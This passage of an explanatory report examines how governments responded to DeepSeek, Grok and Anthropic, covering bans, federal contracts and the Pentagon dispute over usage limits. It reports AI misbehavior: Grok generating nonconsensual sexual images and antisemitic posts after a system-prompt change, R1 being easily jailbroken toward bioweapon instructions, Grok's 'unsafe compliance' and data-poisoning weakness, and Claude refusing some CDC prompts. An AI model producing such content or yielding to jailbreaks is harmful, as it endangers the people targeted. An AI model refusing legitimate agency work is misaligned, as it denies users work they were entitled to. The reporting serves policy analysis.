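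| US Congress, December 2025 | Pentagon systems and contract work | 2026 defense act, section 1532 | None given; the ban names the developer | No |
| US Homeland Security, 24 July 2026 | Civilian agencies | 2018 supply-chain security law | Threats not specified | Unknown |

### If DeepSeek had refused every dangerous request

If R1 had refused every request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the bans on DeepSeek would almost certainly still stand, with two possible exceptions. The Garante would still have found an English-only privacy policy and data on Chinese servers. Taiwan would still have had a Chinese product in its offices, and the Czech agency could have kept nearly every paragraph of its warning. Section 1532 would apply unchanged. The House notice might have read differently if R1 really was writing malware, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the Homeland Security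 order would have changed.

The treatment of other developers supports this. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools, including both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office computers because the tools put confidential documents at risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 on Cisco's red-team test, but none of the orders in the table targets it.

Officials also gave DeepSeek no way to regain access by improving its refusals. A government that wanted stronger misuse safeguards could have named a test and a passing score. The Korean commission did set specific conditions for privacy, and DeepSeek met them in about ten weeks, so the company could be persuaded to change by specific demands.

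Many of the bans do not cover the downloadable model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of misuse. The privacy association IAPP notes that an organization running the model on its own servers sends no prompts to DeepSeek or to China. Self-hosting therefore removes most of the data risk, but it makes the bioweapons risk worse. The Czech exemption permits this version, which is the easiest to misuse. In India, a minister said the country could host DeepSeek on its own servers after security checks, despite the finance ministry's circular.

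Some American rules do cover the model itself. Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, and the Homeland Security order covers products developed using DeepSeek. In August 2025, the University of Idaho, applying Department of Energy requirements, banned even downloadable DeepSeek models from the department's devices. These rules would make sense if officials distrusted the model as well as the app. But they may have feared hidden flaws in software that handles sensitive work, and banning the model from government devices does not stop anyone else from downloading it.

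The best evidence that governments penalized weak safeguards is Jacqueline Deal's testimony in favor of a ban in Kansas. In *Risks to Kansans from DeepSeek*, Deal (2025) warned that people could easily manipulate the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. Deal added that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude and was therefore a greater danger to public safety. A ban based on this reasoning would be a penalty for weak safeguards. Legislators heard the testimony two weeks after Cisco published its result, and they passed a ban two months after hearing it.

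However, Deal was not identified as holding public office, and bioweapons was one of Deal's four points, along with censorship, disinformation and surveillance. The legislature's description of the bill, reproduced on LegiPlex's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* page, refers to DeepSeek and other AI platforms "controlled by a country of concern". The bill also bans genetic sequencers made in a foreign adversary. Some legislators may have voted for the bill because of bioweapons, but its restrictions depend on who controls a product.

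The US commerce secretary's warning against foreign AI also drew on CAISI's results, but nobody lost access to DeepSeek because of it.

The written reasons may also understate how worried officials were about misuse, since they could already act under privacy and cybersecurity laws. This is less likely for the first bans, because the Navy acted before any of the red-team reports came out and Italy acted the day before Cisco's. It remains possible for the later bans.

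Whatever the governments' motives, DeepSeek lost some access to Western markets. Italy's ban was still in force a year later, and Christakis and Raj say regulation has kept the company's share of Western markets low. They cite Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. Regulation may explain less of the difference between those countries and the West than they suggest, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in any of the three.

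### Why Grok's images drew a response

Regulators who acted against Grok objected to the sexualized images of real people it produced on X. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it the next day. The regulator had sent notices to X and xAI and considered their response inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok later that week. All three countries restored access by early February, after the companies added safeguards or promised to.

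Other authorities opened investigations, each under a law that it already enforced:

- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.
- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later Bonta ordered xAI to stop producing and distributing such images, citing state law on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material.
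- The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. It wanted to know whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features.
- French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices on 3 February. Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry under the GDPR two weeks later.

These first steps were blocks, orders and inquiries rather than fines, but they were enough to make X change Grok. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it said that its Grok account would no longer edit pictures for any user to show real people in revealing clothes, and that it would block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. The chatbot itself still produced such images on request after these changes.

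Governments penalized Grok because it lacked a misuse safeguard, but they banned DeepSeek for other reasons. If Grok had refused every request to undress people in images, Indonesia would have had no reason to block it and Ofcom would have had nothing to investigate. But that safeguard would have protected people from humiliation and abuse. Regulators showed no interest in how Grok handled questions about pathogens, so even a perfect bioweapons filter wouldn't have prevented any of these cases.

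Officials could see the harm because Grok posted many of the pictures publicly, under the original photographs. The victims were real people who could complain to the police, a newspaper or a member of parliament. Much of the material was already illegal, so regulators did not have to wait for a new law or argue about whether a crime might happen. By contrast, when a chatbot gives a tester instructions for a nerve agent, the harm is still only possible, there is no victim to complain, and the tester is usually a researcher. After an actual attack, there would be victims and a crime, and a regulator might act as fast as Indonesia did.

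The authorities that blocked or investigated Grok were acting as regulators on behalf of the public, as were the Garante and the Korean privacy commission when they acted against DeepSeek. Governments that banned DeepSeek from their own devices were acting as customers or employers choosing their own tools. Their written reasons mainly concerned their own data and networks, much as a bank's would.

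Governments' roles as regulator and customer can also conflict. In the week that Ofcom and California began investigating Grok, the Pentagon announced that it would put the chatbot on its networks.

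## xAI's federal contracts after the Grok controversies

The deal the Pentagon announced in January 2026 was one of several that xAI won from federal agencies during or after a public scandal over Grok. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, appears to have dropped a deal because of Grok's behavior, but it signed a new one about seven weeks later. The scandals were about offensive output. Some officials also objected to Grok's weak safeguards, but the deals went ahead.

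### A Pentagon contract after the antisemitic posts

In early July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler in its replies to users on X, and xAI temporarily took it offline, PolitiFact reported that week. The chatbot also called itself "MechaHitler" and posted conspiracy theories about people with Jewish surnames. Someone had apparently added a line telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims to its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before any question. xAI apologized and blamed a code update, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*.

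On 14 July, about a week after the posts, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts with xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most that the Pentagon can pay under the contract, and actual orders may total far less. People often omit the words "up to". For example, Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) refers to a $200 million contract. All four companies got the same ceiling, so it doesn't show how the Pentagon ranked them.

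The Pentagon probably chose xAI before the posts appeared, since such contracts take time to arrange, though xAI seems to have joined late. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official said xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. Either way, the Pentagon could have postponed xAI's award for a few weeks and announced the other three.

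The same office had turned Grok down under President Biden. People familiar with that decision told The Wall Street Journal that the sources of Grok's training data were hard to trace, that Grok didn't follow federal standards for responsible AI and had weak guardrails, and that xAI had not done enough red-teaming (*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*, 2026).

This comes close to a buyer penalty for weak safeguards, though it happened before 2025 and the evidence comes from anonymous sources. The penalty ended within six months of the change of president. xAI had released a new model by then, so the office may have had better grounds for approval. But in the statement Albon quotes, the office's head, Doug Matty, explained the July awards by talking about speeding up the military's use of commercial AI and didn't mention guardrails.

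### GSA drops Grok and takes it back

GSA had started preparing its own deal with xAI before the scandal. Its staff met xAI representatives on 4 June, and FedScoop found an xAI service agreement, marked as approved by GSA on 26 June, on a reseller's website. In early August GSA announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT for a nominal price, and similar agreements with Anthropic and Google followed. xAI was missing from these deals and from USAi, a site that GSA launched that month so that federal employees could try different models.

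Wired then reported that GSA had planned to include xAI and changed its mind. Two people familiar with the discussions told the magazine they believed the antisemitic posts were the reason, according to FedScoop. GSA did not confirm this. A spokesperson said the agency was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

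The timing of GSA's reversal fits Grok's posts better than it fits the obvious alternative explanation, Musk's quarrel with President Trump. Musk broke with Trump in June, and Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. But GSA apparently approved the service agreement in late June, after the two had fallen out, and the Pentagon signed with xAI in July.

On 25 September GSA announced an agreement after all. According to its release, agencies could buy Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents each for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 a year and Google 47 cents, while Meta offered its models free. Musk chose 42 as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*.

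xAI therefore started about seven weeks later than OpenAI. The lost sales were trivial. If 100 agencies had each paid 42 cents for 18 months, the total would have been $42, and seven weeks' worth of that is less than $4. Heise's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* also concluded, before the September agreement, that the company had probably not lost much business at these prices.

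The delay could still have hurt xAI by giving its rivals a head start. Technology companies sell to agencies for almost nothing, hoping that employees will come to depend on the product and the agency will later pay full price. GSA was also considering a faster route through FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, for companies that took part. But the delay lasted seven weeks, which is short compared with an 18-month agreement, and nobody has shown that it led an agency to choose another chatbot.

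GSA cited safety testing as its reason for taking Grok back. Its AI safety team tried to reproduce the problems from July, tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. An official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*) that the agency then decided Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. Four days before the announcement, Musk and Trump had shaken hands in public at their first meeting since their quarrel. The tests may have been decisive, or the agency may have used them to justify a decision that had become politically easier.

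Either way, xAI could get back in without improving its protection against weapons misuse, because GSA was worried about hate speech.

### What GSA's safety team looked for

GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the testing method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers ran a model first without a system prompt to see its default behavior, then with a normal system prompt, and finally with a "negative" one, presumably written to bring out bad behavior. Whitman said the team wanted to attack the model "from as many angles as possible".

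An official quoted by Nazzaro said a model had to go through three evaluations before it could join USAi: a safety check, which covered harms such as hate speech, a test of how well it answered questions, and red-teaming. A guide in the agency's public code also mentions toxicity and misinformation. The red-teaming could have included requests for help with weapons, but the harms officials named in public were the kind that had just embarrassed xAI.

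The team's later findings were less favorable. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that GSA staff had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The staff wrote that the problems went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", where compliance means doing what the user asks. Futurism reported that concerns about Grok reached the head of the agency, Ed Forst.

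"Unguarded configurations" probably refers to tests without a system prompt or added filters. If so, the finding doesn't contradict the September approval, because an agency can make Grok acceptable for its staff by adding protections. Those protections wouldn't apply to the public app. Federal employees are unlikely to use Grok for bioterrorism, so an agency that tests only its own version will miss most of the danger to outsiders.

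The one lasting effect of the staff's concerns was to help keep Grok off USAi. The model was still unavailable there in late February 2026, more than six months after the site's launch, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that this was largely because of safety. GSA officials followed instructions to put xAI's logo on the site, but employees who saw it still couldn't use Grok.

Grok's absence from USAi was a longer penalty than the August reversal. It may also be a better example of a penalty for weak safeguards, because staff complained that Grok did unsafe things on request. But it was very mild, since USAi is a place to experiment and agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents whether or not it was listed there. OpenAI's models weren't available there in February either, so a developer could be absent for other reasons.

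### Who objected, and to what

Members of Congress objected to the contracts within days. The Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, condemned the Pentagon award on the Senate floor, and a group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the danger of relying on a compromised product and an "unaccountable CEO". Two senior Democrats on the House oversight committee, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, demanded information from GSA about cybersecurity approval and the benefit to Musk's businesses, FedScoop reported.

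The advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) organized a letter from more than 30 organizations on 28 August, asking the White House budget office to block Grok across the government. The signatories cited ideological bias, erratic behavior and tolerance of hate speech. They argued that Grok violated Trump's own order against "woke AI", which requires models used by the government to be neutral. They wrote again in October, after the GSA deal, and in February 2026, when Public Citizen (2026) added sexually exploitative output to the complaints. They may have chosen the neutrality argument because it was the most likely to persuade this administration, so it may not have been their main concern.

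Senator Warren came closest to raising catastrophic misuse. In a letter to Hegseth on 10 September 2025, she wrote that Grok did not seem to apply customary safety filters and "will happily give you advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks". But she asked the Pentagon five questions on other matters: Musk's influence on the contract, whether his cost-cutting team had reviewed it, what work it covered, how the military would use Grok, and who would be accountable for failures. She did not ask whether anyone had tested how Grok responded to requests for help with weapons.

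A second letter followed on 15 March 2026, after the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to let Grok into classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published its ten questions, including whether the Pentagon had tested Grok and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems other agencies had found. Warren warned of leaks of military information, cyberattacks on Grok and mistakes in choosing targets. All of these would harm the military's own operations or result from its own use of Grok.

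Some Pentagon staff had also objected. The team led by Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, circulated memos on Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Johnson left in February 2026 partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI.

The National Security Agency had also reviewed several models in a classified study in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, such as Claude. These concerns deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. In more recent tests, the government found Grok unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Buyers have good reason to fear this because their own work would suffer.

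Officials answered these objections in general terms. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said the agency rigorously evaluated all frontier models, including xAI's, and had followed its procedures. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI one of the country's "national champion" AI companies and looked forward to deploying Grok. Neither statement addressed the finding about unsafe compliance.

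### Grok's entry to GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its more than 3 million personnel access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Later that month it signed an agreement to add Grok in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Hegseth promoted the plan in January, during the scandal over sexualized images. Grok became available on 31 August 2026.

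The delay was probably not a penalty. The Pentagon had promised both Grok and ChatGPT in December, and they joined the platform on the same day, so the same thing probably held up both. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept the third promised model, Claude, off the platform, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

The Pentagon emphasized in its announcement that Grok had clearance for Impact Level 5, or IL5. Impact levels are the department's ratings for cloud systems, and IL5 is the highest for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Fortune (2026) notes that most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Under the rating, a commander can let staff put a confidential contract document into the system without breaking the rules on storing such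 data.

IL5 certifies how a system protects the data it holds, which has little to do with what the model will output. A chatbot that explained nerve agents to anyone who asked could qualify if it ran on sufficiently secure servers. The rating also doesn't apply to the public version of Grok, which an attacker would be much more likely to use.

GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August, according to the Department of War. They had spent nine months with Gemini, so many were already used to it when Grok joined the platform.

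### Contracts without many users

Agencies that could buy Grok mostly didn't use it. In May 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, and many entries don't name a supplier.

| Developer | Named uses in the 2025 federal inventory |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, including Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
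| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

Reuters also describes two other agencies using Grok to draft documents and social media posts, so the true figure may be slightly higher than three. Agencies could not get Grok through GSA's agreement until late September, so they had about three months to adopt it before the end of the year. But Anthropic's agreement was only about six weeks older, and Claude had nearly nine times as many uses.

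People mostly cited quality as the reason for avoiding Grok. A Pentagon source told Reuters that engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used Gemini and Claude partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok had not met the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person didn't specify those requirements, which might have included safeguards. xAI had also only recently begun to seek FedRAMP's high-level approval, which agencies need for sensitive work.

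Looser safeguards may even have helped Grok with some officials. The Journal reported that they found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that readily plays a hostile state or a terrorist is valuable to military planners and dangerous in public use for much the same reason.

### What was known about dangerous requests

The public evidence on Grok and weapons was thinner than the evidence on DeepSeek. Warren's line about murders and terrorist attacks came from a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, published on 28 February 2025, so officials could have read it before the Pentagon award four and a half months later. But the line doesn't give a success rate, and it covers ordinary murder as well as mass-casualty attacks.

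Critics were already complaining that Grok lacked proper safety testing when GSA announced its agreement in September, according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025). Musk has said that Grok was at times "too compliant to user prompts", a remark that Public Citizen quoted to the budget office. *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, published a legal argument that the administration's own guidelines ruled out any system whose developer had not demonstrated robust safety testing that the public could verify.

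| Date | Deal | Evidence on dangerous requests that critics or staff had raised | What officials emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Pentagon contract, up to $200 million | Vox article; earlier doubts inside the Pentagon, not yet public | Faster use of commercial AI |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA agreement, 42 cents per agency | Warren's first letter, citing advice on terrorist attacks | Tests for bias and the cause of the July posts; low price |
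| December 2025 | Agreement to join GenAI.mil | No major addition in the letters and reports above | IL5 clearance; live information from X |
| February 2026 | Reported agreement on classified systems | GSA's finding of "unsafe compliance", public four days later | xAI as a "national champion" |
| 31 August 2026 | Launch on GenAI.mil | The same finding, public for six months | IL5 clearance; choice of suppliers |

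The last deal is the most informative because by August 2026 the Pentagon had the Journal's report, Warren's questions and its own staff's memos. Officials must have known that people considered Grok's guardrails weak. They may have privately concluded that xAI had fixed the problem, but the launch announcement didn't mention it.

"Unsafe compliance" is also too vague to prove that Grok would help with a weapon. GSA's staff might have been describing slurs, sexual content or instructions for nerve agents. The distinction matters because the agency had set out to look for hate speech.

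### Why agencies bought Grok anyway

Price doesn't explain much. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) points out that xAI undercut OpenAI, but the difference was at most 58 cents in the first year, too little to affect an agency's choice. All the companies were charging almost nothing.

The agencies' wish for several suppliers better explains xAI's contracts. Gruenbaum told the Journal in September 2025 that GSA liked having "strong competition and market tension" between the companies. The Pentagon said that adding Grok to GenAI.mil would prevent dependence on one supplier. An agency with this policy can buy Grok, Claude and Gemini without deciding which is safest, as long as each meets a minimum standard. The developer with the weakest safeguards loses nothing if it meets that standard. The agency would penalize weak safeguards only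 if the standard included resistance to misuse.

Political favor is harder to assess. Musk had worked in the White House until shortly before the award, and the cost-cutting team he led there had promoted Grok, even telling Homeland Security officials to use it before their department had approved it. When the Journal's report came out, Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* blamed favoritism. But Musk and Trump were publicly at odds when the Pentagon made the award in July 2025, so the president's goodwill at that time can't have been the reason, though Musk's earlier access may have got xAI onto the list.

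xAI had an advantage in the classified work because it agreed to let the military use Grok in all lawful scenarios, a condition Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon was therefore looking for an alternative to Claude in February 2026, though its staff considered Claude more reliable. It cared more about the limits a developer placed on the military than about how well the developer's model resisted criminal misuse.

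## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

xAI kept its federal deals even though some officials considered its guardrails weak. Anthropic lost its work at the Pentagon after insisting on two limits that xAI had not asked for. A government customer did penalize a developer for being stricter, but the limits concerned what the military could do with Claude. They would not have stopped a terrorist or a criminal from using it.

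### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 Anthropic became one of four companies with a contract worth up to $200 million.

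The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026, the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Its contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or shut the model down, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

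In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them.

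Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. He objected to use in weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models might resolve the objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

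### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could justify both threats, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

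Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude for payroll.

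The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies had already started removing them. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, GSA took it off USAi, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used it. But on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

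The ban threatened far more money than the contract was worth. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. The company made that estimate for a lawsuit, but customers were clearly worried. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

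Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March the court in California suspended the measures it was reviewing, which limited the damage. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime. The publicity had also brought Claude many new consumers.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than a vendor, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress and the courts limit what both may do, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. A company that sells the Air Force a bomber doesn't get to approve its targets, and on this view a company that sells it software shouldn't get to approve how the software is used. If existing surveillance law is too weak, the argument goes, Congress should strengthen it for everyone instead of leaving the rules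 to whichever vendor wins a contract.

The practical argument is that contract terms can cause trouble during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. It is also unclear exactly what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous", and an officer with minutes to act may not be able to get a lawyer's opinion. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides had already disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation.

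According to Anthropic, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned. The district court found no evidence that, beyond its usage policy, Anthropic had sought any role in approving operations.

Michael also argued that a company hostile to the military's aims might build its own views into the next version of Claude, where they would be hard to detect. This is conceivable, since developers do train models to refuse some requests, but it could happen with any developer's model. The government conceded in court that Claude's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before using it.

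These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but much weaker reasons to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, because that ban would not have given military officers any more freedom to use AI.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | First case | Second case |
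|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| The government's motive, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
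| Practical effect | Overturns this designation and stops agencies from enforcing Trump's order | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contractors' work on them |

The district court called the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless". It found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond first and had misused a law meant for saboteurs. The judge thought it especially telling that no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in the two years Anthropic's restrictions had been in place, and that the memo justifying the designation was written one business day after Hegseth announced it. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

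The appeals court was more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation, which it said posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

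The disagreement about motive affects what other developers should learn from the case. If the appeals court is right, the government penalized Anthropic for its limits, but on the district court's view, Anthropic might have lost little more than a contract if it had kept the argument private. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, announced hours after the ban, fits the district court's view better, since Altman said it contained the same core limits. Amodei disputed this in an internal memo that later leaked, calling the deal's protections "safety theater".

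On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it and noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

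For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the August ruling lets civilian agencies buy it. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the military's business. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Contractors may avoid Claude more than the law requires, since a company with a large defense contract has little reason to take the risk when it can use other chatbots. The Justice Department told the California court that the designation under section 3252 did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing military software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But after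 the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

### The request for a model that seldom refuses

Contract papers released in September 2026 suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals as well as fewer contract limits. The papers cover the four companies' 2025 deals and some later amendments. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and that many of the more than 400 pages were heavily redacted.

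P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day. OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that The Intercept appeared to have an early draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

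The government's answers were less consistent. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss later said the phrase does not appear in any current contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). His statement does not rule out that an earlier contract contained it.

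It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but OpenAI confirmed in its explanation that the Pentagon asked for it. The request is more directly about misuse safeguards than Anthropic's two limits are, because it concerns trained refusals.

Even so, the Pentagon may have had ordinary reasons to want a more permissive model. Military staff need answers to questions that a public chatbot should refuse, such as how a nerve agent would spread through a base or how to break into an enemy's network. A model that refuses those questions is of little use to them, and a more permissive version on a closed military network doesn't make the public ChatGPT any easier to misuse. The remaining danger is that an insider misuses the model or someone steals it. The redactions make it unclear whether the Pentagon wanted any refusals kept for such cases.

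### Limits on the customer and safeguards against criminals

The district court listed three protections on Claude: training, monitoring software and the usage policy that customers accept. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about the usage policy.

Anthropic had already relaxed its monitoring for the Pentagon. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the software cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company was evidently willing to monitor a vetted government buyer much less than it monitors the public. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to weaken the filters on the public version.

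If Anthropic had dropped its two restrictions but kept every filter against bioweapons and cyberattacks in its public products, the Pentagon would probably have signed, since Michael thought a deal was close even after the designation. If Anthropic had instead removed those filters and kept the two restrictions, Hegseth would have had the same complaint. The ban is therefore good evidence that a customer may punish limits on its own behavior, but weak evidence about how customers regard safeguards against misuse by other people.

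However, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, Stanciuc reports. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. The district court doesn't specify the subject of those prompts, but a public health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a filter cannot easily distinguish its scientists from people posing as them.

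Anthropic dealt with this friction by working with the CDC and its other suppliers to enable uses that suited the agency's mission, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A developer can apparently keep strict public safeguards and still serve a government agency if it is willing to set up different access for customers it can identify. This takes some effort, but is much less of a burden than losing the customer.

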